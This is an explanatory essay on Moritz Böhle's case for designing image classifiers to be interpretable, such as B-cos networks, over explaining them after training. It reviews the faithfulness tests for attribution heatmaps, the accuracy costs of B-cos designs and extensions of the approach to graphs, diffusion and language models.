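# Moritz Böhle's argument for interpretability by design over post-hoc explanation

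## Böhle's position and the terms it rests on

Moritz Böhle is a machine-learning researcher who has studied how to make the decisions of neural networks understandable to people. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody can tell from looking at these numbers why the network gave one answer and not another. To find out, researchers can apply a separate explanation method after training, called a post-hoc method, or they can design the network from the start so that its own computation supplies the explanation. Böhle argues for the second approach in image classification, and much of his argument depends on what he means by "explanation".

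Böhle came to interpretability from physics and computational neuroscience, which he studied in Berlin. According to his CV, he began his doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken in March 2019. His advisers, Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz, co-authored the work on the two network designs his argument relies on, the CoDA and B-cos networks. He also tested existing explanation methods with Schiele and with Sukrut Rao, who ran the experiments. He defended his doctorate on 3 May 2024, and his thesis, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2024), is still the fullest statement of his position.

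Böhle has since moved to Kyutai, an AI laboratory in Paris, and changed subject. Some of his work on interpretability came out after the thesis. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' page *Moritz Böhle (PhD Student)* lists *How to Probe* (2025), on improving post-hoc explanations, and *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024), on converting ordinary networks into B-cos networks. *B-cosification* already gives his affiliation as Kyutai, with a note that he did the work at the institute. Of his Kyutai papers, *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) is about more efficient ways to feed images into a language model, and *Vision-Speech Models* (Royer, Böhle and colleagues, 2026) is about teaching a speech model to converse about pictures.

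Böhle discussed the B-cos work in a 2022 interview with CVPR Daily, the magazine of a large computer-vision conference. He also lists talks at a workshop at the conference and at MIT's Vision & Graphics Seminar. He told the magazine that he hoped to extend the approach to language and audio. *B-cos LM*, a later paper listed on Rao's web page *b-cos-networks*, does this for language by converting pre-trained language models.

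### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier gives a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "harp". The program represents the photograph as a long row of numbers, typically three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. The network multiplies these by its own numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. The results pass to another layer, usually after a simple non-linear step, and that layer does the same with different weights, and so on through many layers. Training means running the network on labelled photographs and gradually adjusting the weights until it tends to pick the right label.

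The network outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each label. It chooses the label with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability after a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Someone who wants to know why the network chose "goldfinch" can therefore ask where the goldfinch logit came from.

The usual answer is an attribution heatmap, a picture laid over the photograph in which the colour at each spot represents how much that spot counted towards a chosen logit. In Böhle's figures, red marks what raised the logit and blue marks what lowered it. A heatmap with red on the bird's head and nothing on the branch suggests that the network relied on the head. However, a heatmap can look sensible and still misrepresent what the network relied on.

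### Explanation, faithfulness, interpretation

Böhle defines an explanation as a simplified representation that faithfully describes a model, or some aspect of it, and answers a specific question in a way people can easily understand. He uses "faithfulness" to mean how accurately the representation reflects that aspect. Strictly, this definition excludes unfaithful explanations. In practice, he calls whatever an explanation method produces an "explanation" and then judges it by whether people can understand it and whether it is accurate.

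The specific question matters more than it may seem. Böhle's is "Which input features were most relevant for the decision?", where the features are pixels or regions of the image. He contrasts it with a question that sounds similar, namely which features the output would react to most if someone changed them slightly. The gradient, a quantity that calculus supplies for any such network, answers the question about slight changes, and answers it faithfully within a small neighbourhood of the image. It need not answer the question about relevance at all. So a description can be perfectly accurate and still fail as an explanation, because it is accurate about something else. (Gradients of deep networks also tend to be noisy, which is a problem for the human reader.)

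In the thesis, an interpretation is a simplified representation of the model that is used to produce explanations. Interpretations differ in how much they simplify. The full list of weights together with the network's layout describes everything and simplifies nothing. At the other extreme, class activation mapping, a popular heatmap method, uses the last layer to represent the whole network. Böhle calls a model inherently interpretable if its designers have ensured that a simplified representation of its computation exists. This is a looser requirement than the everyday sense of the phrase, because nobody has to be able to follow the network as a whole, so long as some simpler object matches what it computed.

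### The linear classifier as a model of a good explanation

The simpler object Böhle has in mind is a linear classifier, which has a single layer and no non-linear steps. Take one with three inputs and the weights (2, −1, 0.5), and give it the input (3, 1, 2). Its output is

2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 − 1 + 1 = 6.

The contributions of the three inputs are 6, −1 and 1, which add up exactly to the output of 6. Researchers call this property completeness. No separate method had to estimate the contributions, because they are the terms that the classifier added together. They show that the output was 6 because of the first input, since the second and third contributions cancel out.

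The same classifier shows how relevance differs from sensitivity. Its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) for every input, so the output is always most sensitive to the first feature. But for the input (0, 1, 20), the contributions are 0, −1 and 10, giving an output of 9, and the first feature contributes nothing. An input of zero never contributes, however large its weight, so if zero stands for black, a black pixel cannot count as evidence for a crow. The way an image is encoded as numbers therefore affects what the explanation can show.

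A plain linear classifier is too weak for photographs because it applies the same weights to every one. Böhle instead lets the weights change with the image, a property called dynamic linearity. He writes the output as y = W(x)x, where x is the image and W(x) is a table of weights that the network computes for each image, with one row for each label. Multiplying the goldfinch row by the image, number by number, gives a map of contributions that sum to the goldfinch logit, just as 6, −1 and 1 summed to 6. The map matches the logit exactly but applies only to that image, because the next photograph gets a different W(x), which can't be predicted from the first map.

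### The argument

Put in order, Böhle's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Where the stakes of a decision are high, an unfaithful explanation does harm.
2. Nobody can rely on a fixed post-hoc method to be faithful for every network.
3. It is possible to build a network whose explanation is an exact summary of its computation.
4. Designers can make that summary readable at little cost in accuracy.
5. So designers should build for interpretability from the start.

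Böhle's claim about harm is mainly about medicine, where a wrong decision can be fatal. He cites experiments by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which people trusted a model's predictions significantly more when an explanation came with them, and would give up a good deal of performance to have one, especially in high-risk settings. If explanations raise trust in this way, he reasons, unfaithful ones could "engender a false sense of trust". For example, a heatmap that looks right could lead a doctor to accept a diagnosis they might otherwise have doubted. The experiments measured trust, not injuries, but misplaced trust in a diagnosis could easily lead to injury.

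The claim about post-hoc methods is more contentious. Böhle supports it with experiments and an argument about how networks learn. In the experiments, Rao, Böhle and Schiele set up networks so that certain regions of an image could not affect a logit, but some popular methods still marked those regions as important. The argument is that what a network computes depends on details of its training, sometimes on a single setting, while post-hoc methods do not take training into account. Böhle cites earlier findings that two common kinds of explanation, those based on gradients and those based on attention scores, change drastically with the training procedure. He writes that his own results of this sort "challenge post-hoc explanation approaches on a fundamental level".

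That is a little stronger than the reasoning allows. If a method's validity depends on how the network was trained, users have to check the method for each network, but some of those checks may succeed. Böhle comes close to granting this. He asks researchers to assess whether a given approximation holds for each model, and he lists when post-hoc explanations are reliable among the important open problems. His premise has force because the check is so hard to carry out. To know whether a heatmap is right, one would have to know what the network used, and anyone who knew that would not need the heatmap. CVPR Daily paraphrases him as making the same point.

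A linear summary of a network can be exact without being easy to interpret. *B-Cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) describes a single linear transformation that "faithfully summarises the full model computations". On the project's web page, Böhle and colleagues write, "By knowing the how, we can faithfully reflect the decision making process". But many ordinary networks already have a summary of this kind. If a network's only non-linear step is the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero, then the network acts as a linear function for any given image. Böhle accepts that this function describes the network faithfully, but its contribution maps look like noise.

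He therefore asks for networks that combine good performance, faithful explanations, and explanations that people can understand. Ordinary networks of the kind just described have the first two. An earlier design by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, the self-explaining neural network, made explanations easier to understand but, in Böhle's judgement, lost accuracy as a result. He believes his own networks were the first to do well on all three.

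The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, and Böhle supports its claim about accuracy better than its claim about readability. His strongest B-cos networks label more than 80% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and he describes the overall loss as "relatively minor costs in performance". He went further in the interview with CVPR Daily, saying that "if we design the models the right way, we can maintain accuracy". His evidence for readability is heatmaps that look detailed and score well when researchers test whether they fall on the right part of an image. He acknowledges in the thesis that he has no studies with human participants, so he expects these maps to help a doctor or an engineer understand a network better but has not measured whether they do.

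Böhle recommends putting effort into designing interpretable networks, but he does not call for a ban on post-hoc explanation. He notes that post-hoc explanations often agree with meaningful patterns in the data, and cites his own early study of Alzheimer's brain scans as one example. He also notes an obstacle to interpretability by design that is unrelated to faithfulness. Many applications now start from a large network that someone else has trained, sometimes at a cost of millions of dollars, and it is too late to design that network differently. He therefore proposed converting such networks into interpretable ones, which Arya, Rao and colleagues later attempted.

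### What Böhle takes from Cynthia Rudin

The general argument predates Böhle's work, and he repeatedly cites its best-known advocate, Rudin (2018). In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she attacked the practice of training an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. She writes, "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched the original model completely would be that model, and the opaque model would be unnecessary.

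Rudin also shows that a second model can match the first one's outputs without correctly explaining how it produced them. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though the first model never used race. Böhle's premises about harm and post-hoc methods come from Rudin's argument, as does his doubt that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, an idea she calls a myth.

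Rudin and Böhle draw their evidence on that last point from different kinds of data. Rudin's is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities. A three-line rule list using age and number of past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in American courts that needs more than 130 factors. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Images are different because a single pixel means nothing on its own, and Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. Böhle set out to provide the missing evidence for images.

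In exchange, Böhle accepts a weaker notion of interpretability than Rudin's. For Rudin, an interpretable model usually has a constrained form, for instance so few terms that a person can hold them in mind together. A B-cos network is as large as other deep networks, and nobody can understand it as a whole. A person instead gets W(x) for one image. This is also how Böhle avoids Rudin's dilemma. His explanation matches the computation exactly for the image at hand, but it doesn't replace the model, because one still needs the network to produce W(x) for the next image.

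Rudin's complaint about heatmaps is harder for Böhle to answer. She prints two attention maps for a photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Böhle's maps do change with the label, so this example does not apply to them. But Rudin also objects that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not reveal how the network uses it, and a contribution map still mostly shows location. Böhle partly answers this by displaying the weights themselves as a coloured picture, so that a viewer can see the pattern the network responded to.

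## The case against explaining a finished network

Böhle's second premise is that nobody can rely on a fixed post-hoc method to be faithful for every network. He means attribution methods, which produce heatmaps for networks that are already trained. Böhle points out that a general method of this kind would let engineers build networks for accuracy alone and explain them afterwards, and would make networks already in use more transparent.

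### How the methods work

Gradient-based methods work backwards from the logit, through the layers, to the pixels. The simplest shows the gradient itself, and Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. The user chooses the rule for dividing the logit, for example whether to count only the contributions that raised it.

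Activation-based methods usually start from the last layer that still has a spatial layout. This layer consists of many coarse grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, a popular example, multiplies each grid by a single weight, the logit's average gradient over that grid, and adds up the results.

Perturbation-based methods alter the image and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the network's internals. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image, RISE covers it with many random masks, and LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs for many altered copies.

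### A heatmap that agreed with the doctors

Böhle first worked with these methods on a medical problem. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019), Böhle, Eitel and colleagues trained a network to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. They had 969 scans of 344 people, and the network classified 88% of the test scans correctly. LRP's heatmaps were strongest in and around the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Among correctly identified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there (a correlation of −0.56). Guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method, showed no such relationship.

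The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that three studies of this kind all picked out the hippocampi and other parts of the temporal lobe. These findings are less independent than they seem, because the two studies that the review includes in its tables both used scans of 344 people from the same database.

Böhle came to see such results as encouraging but inconclusive, because nobody knew which parts of the scan the network had used. The correlation links the heatmap to the disease but doesn't show that the heatmap reflects the network's computation. A heatmap centred on the hippocampus would have looked right to a neurologist even if the network had recognised patients by something else.

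The choice of LRP rule makes the problem worse. Böhle and his co-authors preferred a rule that counts only positive contributions, and they took its closer match with hippocampal volume as support. Under a rule that also weighted negative contributions, the correlation weakened to −0.36, and only five of the ten regions with the most relevance for their size stayed the same. The network had not changed, so they were choosing between explanations of it partly by medical plausibility.

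A heatmap can also contradict what doctors expect, and then it may be very useful. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, found heatmaps indicating that an Alzheimer's classifier depended on image features outside the brain tissue. This does not prove the heatmaps were faithful, but an engineer can follow up such a warning, for instance by blanking out everything except the brain and retesting the network.

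### Tests with a known answer

To judge an attribution method without relying on their expectations, researchers need cases where they know something about the right answer. Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised two sanity checks of this kind in 2018. By Böhle's account, they scrambled either a network's weights or its training labels and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Some methods still gave surprisingly similar heatmaps, which suggests that those heatmaps depended little on what the network had learned.

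Another common test checks whether a heatmap falls on the labelled object. This assumes that the network uses the object to classify the image. A heatmap that faithfully showed a network's reliance on the background would get a low score.

The grid pointing game, which Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced with their CoDA networks, avoids this assumption. The researchers tile images of different classes into one large picture and ask the method to explain one class at a time. The score is

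positive attribution inside the class's tile ÷ positive attribution in the whole picture.

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly over a two-by-two grid scores 0.25. Attribution to the background counts as much as attribution to the object, provided it is in the right tile. The researchers use only images that the network classifies very confidently when shown individually, so that each tile contains good evidence for its class.

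Even so, a low score is ambiguous. If two tiles show different breeds of dog, the fur in one may raise the logit for the other breed, and a faithful heatmap should mark both. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) removes this ambiguity with a test called DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". Each tile passes through the network separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that produces the logits. Each head receives information from only one tile, so any attribution to another tile must be an error.

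The same class also appears in both the top-left and bottom-right tiles. A method that highlights everything resembling the class will mark both, even though only one can have affected the logit being explained. A less strict version, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but lets in a little information from neighbouring tiles, as an ordinary network would.

The extended version of the paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covers seven networks and tests each method on 2,000 heatmaps in each setting. DiPart gave much the same results as DiFull. The table summarizes the other two tests. In it, "pixels" means the method explains the whole network, and "last layer" means it explains only the classification head.

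| Method | Grid pointing game | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients | Poor at the pixels, good at the last layer | Near-perfect |
| LRP with a positive-only rule | Good at every layer | Near-perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Poor at the pixels, good at the last layer | Marks both copies of the repeated class |
| Occlusion | Better towards the last layer | Near-perfect at the pixels, slightly worse later |
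| RISE | Poor at every layer | Poor at every layer |

Grad-CAM fails DiFull because it averages gradients across positions. Suppose a grid records a pattern with strength 4 in both the top-left and the bottom-right tile. The logit's gradient is 2 in the top-left tile and 0 in the other three, which are disconnected from the logit. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both tiles 0.5 × 4 = 2. Multiplying position by position would give the correct values, 8 and 0. Layer-CAM, a related method that skips the averaging, passes the test. RISE, by contrast, credits a disconnected region whenever that region shares a mask with one that matters.

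The gradient-based methods pass DiFull almost automatically, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, so passing is weak evidence for a method. DiFull also can't show whether a heatmap is right inside the correct tile. Rao and colleagues describe it as a coarse sanity check that every faithful method should pass.

LRP had the best results overall, but Rao and colleagues showed that even its success on DiFull is fragile. They inserted an extra layer with two new units. One adds up the activity from all the disconnected tiles, and the other computes the same sum with a minus sign. The two cancel, so the network's outputs don't change. But a rule that counts only positive contributions leaves out the negative unit, so it assigns nearly all of the relevance to tiles that cannot affect the logit. Nobody would build a network this way by accident, but the example proves that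 a positive-only rule, the kind Böhle had favoured for the brain scans, can be badly wrong about a network without any sign of the error in the network's behaviour.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

The same experiments also produced a result more favorable to post-hoc methods. Researchers usually compare Grad-CAM heatmaps computed at the last layer with Input×Gradient heatmaps computed at the pixels. This is unfair, because Grad-CAM then has to explain only the classification head, while Input×Gradient has to explain the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied all the methods at the last layer, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients located the right tile about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of the apparent disagreement between methods had come from using them to explain different amounts of the network.

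Resolution can distort comparisons too. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, uses an older pointing game that counts a hit if the heatmap's highest point lies on the object. Some methods score whole patches of the image, so their "highest point" may be a region of hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the usual rule counts a hit if any of those pixels lies on the object. Picking one pixel at random from that region removes most of LIME's advantage. When every heatmap has the same resolution, the leading methods' scores are closer, and the top method depends on the network.

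These results weaken any argument that post-hoc methods must be unreliable because they disagree so much, but do not show that the methods are faithful, since several methods could agree and all be wrong.

### How training changes the explanation

Böhle's more general argument is that post-hoc methods ignore how a network was trained. The best evidence comes from *How to Probe* (2025), in which Gairola, Böhle and colleagues froze networks that had already learned to represent images and trained only a new final layer to assign labels. They trained this layer once with each of two standard loss functions, which measure the error that training is meant to reduce. Switching from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy raised LRP's score in the grid pointing game from 52% to 92% for a network pre-trained with the DINO method, and from 19% to 51% for one pre-trained with CLIP. In the three vision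 transformers they tested, accuracy differed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

The likely reason is that cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 13 and 11, so training doesn't favour either pair. Adding the same set of weights to every class in the final layer shifts all the logits equally in this way. Gairola and colleagues constructed two final layers that differ only by such a shift and always make the same predictions. LRP's heatmaps for them scored 65.7% and 11.9%. Binary cross-entropy evaluates each label separately, so it penalises a shift that raises the logits of wrong labels.

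This result does not show that either heatmap is unfaithful. The two final layers produce the same probabilities from different logits, and LRP explains a logit. If the logit rises from 3 to 13, a faithful explanation of it should change. But the extra 10 is added to every label's logit, so it doesn't affect which label the network chooses. A user who wants to know why the network chose "goldfinch" over "harp" could explain the difference between the two logits, where the shared part cancels out.

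Gairola and colleagues say their finding also applies to inherently interpretable models. The built-in explanations of Böhle's own B-cos networks changed about as much as post-hoc ones, with the score for DINO rising from 43% to 80%. The finding supports Böhle's view that training matters to explanation, but it gives less reason to prefer one approach over the other.

*How to Probe* also shows how to get better post-hoc explanations. Besides changing the loss function, Gairola and colleagues recommend replacing the single final layer with a small B-cos network of up to three layers. On an otherwise ordinary DINO network, this raised Integrated Gradients' score from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. The added layers make up about a tenth of the model. Someone with a large pre-trained network can therefore improve its explanations without redesigning it, although Grad-CAM did not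 benefit consistently.

### How far the failures reach

Böhle concludes in his thesis that the difficulty of explaining networks faithfully is "to some degree, inherent to the post-hoc approach itself". His experiments support the narrower conclusion that particular methods fail on particular networks. That is enough to refute a claim that Grad-CAM or RISE is faithful for every network, but it doesn't rule out a better post-hoc method.

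It is also fair to object that DiFull modifies the network. In most of the networks that Rao and colleagues tested, the last spatial layer leads straight into a step that averages over the whole image, so every position has the same gradient and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients. DiFull replaces this step with a separate one for each tile, which creates the differences that Grad-CAM averages away. DiPart does the same, so the objection applies to it too. Grad-CAM's failure is more worrying for networks such as VGG19, an older design without the averaging step, where gradients already vary by position.

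Researchers continue to improve post-hoc methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents new methods that need no access to a network's internals, yet they beat several that have it on two standard sets of photographs. The test was again a pointing game, which rewards heatmaps for agreeing with what people marked as the object, so Böhle's complaint about the Alzheimer's heatmaps applies here too.

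Input×Gradient is the most serious counterexample to Böhle's premise. It is a post-hoc method, but on ordinary networks that act as a linear function for any given image, it is exact except for constants that the network adds. It produces the contribution maps that he accepts as faithful but finds too noisy to read.

Rao and colleagues found that blurring the heatmap, so that each point shows roughly the combined contribution of its neighbourhood, can sometimes fix this. On VGG19, blurred Input×Gradient heatmaps located the right tile much better than the originals, and blurred Integrated Gradients even outperformed Grad-CAM while explaining the whole network. But blurring Input×Gradient did not help on ResNets, a more modern design. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which re-centres the numbers passing between layers and so changes which contributions count as positive. When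 they tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation, the benefit disappeared too. Whether a faithful heatmap could be made readable after training therefore depended on a choice the network's designers had already made, probably for unrelated reasons.

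## Building the network so that the explanation is exact

Böhle's third premise is that a network's explanation can be an exact summary of its computation, and his fourth is that designers can make that summary readable with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary networks whose only non-linear steps are rectified linear units (ReLUs) already satisfy the third, provided they add no constants. Each ReLU either passes a number on or blocks it. For any given image, which numbers pass is fixed, so the network only multiplies and adds, and it acts as a linear function of that image.

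An exact map is not necessarily useful, though. Arya and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a common image classifier, in the grid pointing game with nine tiles, where a map that spread its attribution evenly would score 11%. The ordinary network's map scored 21%. Fine-tuning the network without its added constants, which makes the map exact, raised the score only to 34%.

A linear classifier's weights reflect what separates the classes, which may not look like any of them. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two tasks in which a classifier must separate the same cluster of points from different sets of other points. The best linear weights differ greatly between the two tasks. Böhle therefore wanted networks whose weights resemble the pattern they detect, a property called weight-input alignment.

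His first attempt, with Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele, was the CoDA network of 2021. Each unit computes new weights for every input, and the unit's output is large only if those weights align with the input. The explanation maps were detailed, but the design did not scale easily to large image collections. B-cos networks, which followed in 2022, get the same effect with less computation, using ordinary stored weights.

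### The B-cos unit

The weighted sum that an ordinary unit computes, called the dot product, depends on the length of the weight vector, the length of the input and the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of its weight vector at 1 and multiplies the dot product by an extra factor:

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

The designer chooses B. With B = 1, the extra factor equals 1 and the unit is linear. With B = 2, the unit outputs 60% of the dot product when the cosine between the input and the weights is 0.6. Weiyang Liu and colleagues tested an equivalent unit with B = 2 in 2018, to improve accuracy rather than interpretability.

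A B-cos unit's output never exceeds the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. The unit therefore can't produce a larger output by growing its weights, as an ordinary unit can. The same holds for a stack of B-cos units. Training with binary cross-entropy pushes the correct label's logit up, and the network can raise it only by aligning its weights with patterns typical of that label. Raising B strengthens the pressure to align.

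For a given input, the extra factor is a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying all the layers' matrices together gives one matrix, W(x), for the whole network.

Take B = 2 and the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5. The first layer has two units:

- Weights (0.6, 0.8) give a dot product of 5 and a cosine of 1, so the output is 5.
- Weights (1, 0) give a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so the output is 1.8.

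The second layer has one unit with weights (1, 0). Its input is (5, 1.8), which has length 5.31, so the cosine is 5 ÷ 5.31 = 0.94 and the output is 5 × 0.94 = 4.70. Working backwards, this unit multiplied the first unit's output by 0.94, and the first unit multiplied x by (0.6, 0.8). The combined weights are therefore about (0.565, 0.753), and the contributions are

0.565 × 3 = 1.69 and 0.753 × 4 = 3.01,

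which add up to 4.70.

B-cos networks also encode each pixel as six numbers rather than the usual three, so that black pixels can count as evidence. The six numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue and one minus each of these amounts, which gives dark and bright pixels the same total signal. Each colour then has its own direction, so the researchers can turn the weights in W(x) back into a coloured picture. These pictures show only the places that contributed positively to a label, so a viewer can't see the evidence against it.

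### What breaks exactness or readability

Most networks add learned constants, called biases, at each layer. The output is then W(x)x + b(x), and the map leaves out b(x). Böhle and colleagues put biases into small B-cos networks and found that in some, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits. They therefore removed all biases from their convolutional networks, including those in normalisation layers.

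Removing biases and encouraging alignment work much better together. In the ResNet-18 experiments by Arya and colleagues, removing biases alone gave a localisation score of 34%, setting B = 2 alone gave 47%, and doing both gave 88%.

Vision transformers are an exception to the rule against biases. They divide an image into patches and add a learned code, called a positional embedding, to each patch to mark its position. These embeddings affect the logit but are not part of the image. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation in terms of the image alone is therefore incomplete, so "exact" does not strictly apply to their transformers. They kept the embeddings because the maps still looked good and scored well.

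An exact map can also be hard to read because of what the network has learned. Some bias-free networks used the image border, which is present in every photograph, as a substitute for biases. They used the border to raise the logits of all labels, then used the object to lower the logits of the wrong ones. The maps correctly showed this, so they highlighted the border instead of the object.

The training target caused the problem by rewarding the network for making hundreds of wrong logits strongly negative. Böhle and colleagues changed the target for each wrong label from zero to one divided by the number of labels, which the network could reach with a logit of zero. The architecture already made the map exact, and this change made it readable, because the new networks used the object mainly as positive evidence for the right label.

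### Accuracy and cost

The table gives selected ImageNet results from Böhle and colleagues. The networks were standard designs at the time. "Change" is the difference in percentage points from an ordinary version of the same network.

| Network | B-cos accuracy | Change | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% |
| ResNet-152, longer training | 80.2% | −2.1 | 85.3% |
| ConvNext-Tiny, longer training | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% |
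| ViT-Ti (smallest transformer) | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% |
| ViT-L (largest transformer) | 75.1% | −0.7 | 74.0% |

The transformers' localisation scores come from an easier test, with four tiles instead of nine. On the nine-tile test, Integrated Gradients scored about 27% on the ordinary ResNet-50.

"Little cost in accuracy" is therefore fair for ResNets and large transformers but wrong for the smallest transformers. Böhle and his colleagues note that other researchers had carefully tuned the training recipe for the ordinary ConvNext, and they expect similar tuning to help the B-cos version. Part of the lost accuracy comes from removing biases. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained without biases did 2.4 points worse than the B-cos version.

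B-cos units also require more computing time. In the original 2022 experiments, Böhle and colleagues found that training and running time increased by up to 60%, although they expected better software to reduce this. Retraining an existing network is a larger burden.

Arya and colleagues answer this with "B-cosification". They observe that an ordinary network is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and some biases, apart from details they can convert without changing its outputs. So they set B to 2, delete the biases and fine-tune. Across twelve networks, the converted versions were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and needed only about a fifth of the training to match them. The smallest transformer recovered almost all of its original accuracy, reaching 69.3% compared with 70.3%. But a ResNet-50 that started at 80.9% because of a better training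 recipe fell to 77.3%, so conversion can lose some of the benefit of better training.

They also converted CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. Without training on the specific categories, the better of two converted versions classified everyday images with 47.2% accuracy, down from 51.5% for the original. Maps explaining the whole image's match to a phrase were diffuse, but they became much sharper when the researchers explained mainly the parts of the image that best matched the phrase, which is a narrower task.

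### Beyond photographs

The summary can also be exact on other kinds of data, depending on the network. Graph networks classify things such as molecules by passing numbers between linked nodes, which in a molecule are the atoms. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, prove that the summary remains exact if each node adds up what it receives from its neighbours. The summary assigns contributions to the atoms but not to the types of bond between them.

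Image generators are harder to explain exactly. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the main network of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which turns random noise into a picture in steps, guided by a text prompt. The network also receives the noisy picture and the step number, so an explanation in terms of the prompt alone leaves out their contributions, as it would leave out a bias. The researchers could check how much was missing by comparing W(x)x with the generated picture, which it should reproduce. In their example, the reproduction was noticeably too dark, but it matched closely after they rescaled the colours.

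These models also lose some performance. On two chemical datasets, Groß and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.73, against 0.80 and 0.79 for ordinary graph networks. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, the B-cos version scored higher, 0.93 against 0.86. The B-cos image generator produced worse pictures than the ordinary one, and the experiments used only small images of 64 by 64 pixels, from a training set built around five objects.

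*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applies the conversion to three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, for text classification. Converting BERT lowered its accuracy by about one point or less on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews. These models are far smaller than the ones behind current chatbots, so the loss in accuracy could be quite different at that scale.

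The language experiments also showed that raising B, which makes the model easier to explain, can make it less fair. With a higher B, the model relies on fewer words, and this can strengthen a prejudice it has learned from its training data. People had labelled 49% of the test posts containing the word "black" as toxic. The ordinary model flagged 53% of these posts, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 flagged 57%, and the one with B = 2.5 flagged 74%. Wang and colleagues note that clearer explanations make such a bias easier to find.

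The evidence on readability is mixed. Groß and colleagues tested B-cos maps on molecules they had built so that they knew which atoms determined the label. The atoms that the maps ranked highest overlapped with the right ones by 96%, compared with 83% for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary network. The researchers say that this measures plausibility, meaning agreement with a known reason, and not faithfulness.

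Results were worse on chest X-rays. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) found that a grid pattern across the maps made them unsuitable for clinical use. The network shrinks the image between layers by skipping positions, and the grid accurately reflects this skipping. Blurring before each shrinking step removed the grid. On pneumonia scans, with a ResNet-50, this raised the overlap between the brightest parts of the map and the boxes marking the disease from 4.7% to 10.6%.

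Grad-CAM did better on this measure in at least one comparison. On a second set of X-rays, with a larger network, its overlap was 15.6%, against 1.6% for the original B-cos maps and 4.6% for the blurred version. The measure probably favours Grad-CAM's broad patches over fine detail, since it counts only points at least half as bright as the brightest one. It also measures agreement with the boxes, and a map can be faithful to the network without agreeing with them. But a doctor who wants to know roughly where to look may well prefer the Grad-CAM map.

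Wang and colleagues supply some of the evidence from people that Böhle lacked. Five annotators, all students in computer science or computational linguistics, rated explanations of 50 text classifications on a scale of 1 to 5. They found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those of three post-hoc methods and agreed with them more, and both differences were statistically significant. This is encouraging, but the annotators only gave opinions, and the study did not test whether the explanations helped them predict what the model would do or catch its mistakes.

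### What an exact summary leaves out

In the earlier example of a single unit with weights (1, 0), B = 2 and input (3, 4), the output is 1.8, and the map assigns all of it to the first feature and nothing to the second. The second feature still affects the output. Setting it to 0 raises the output to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. With the original input, the weaker alignment scales the output by 0.6. The map treats this factor as fixed, so it doesn't show the second feature's effect.

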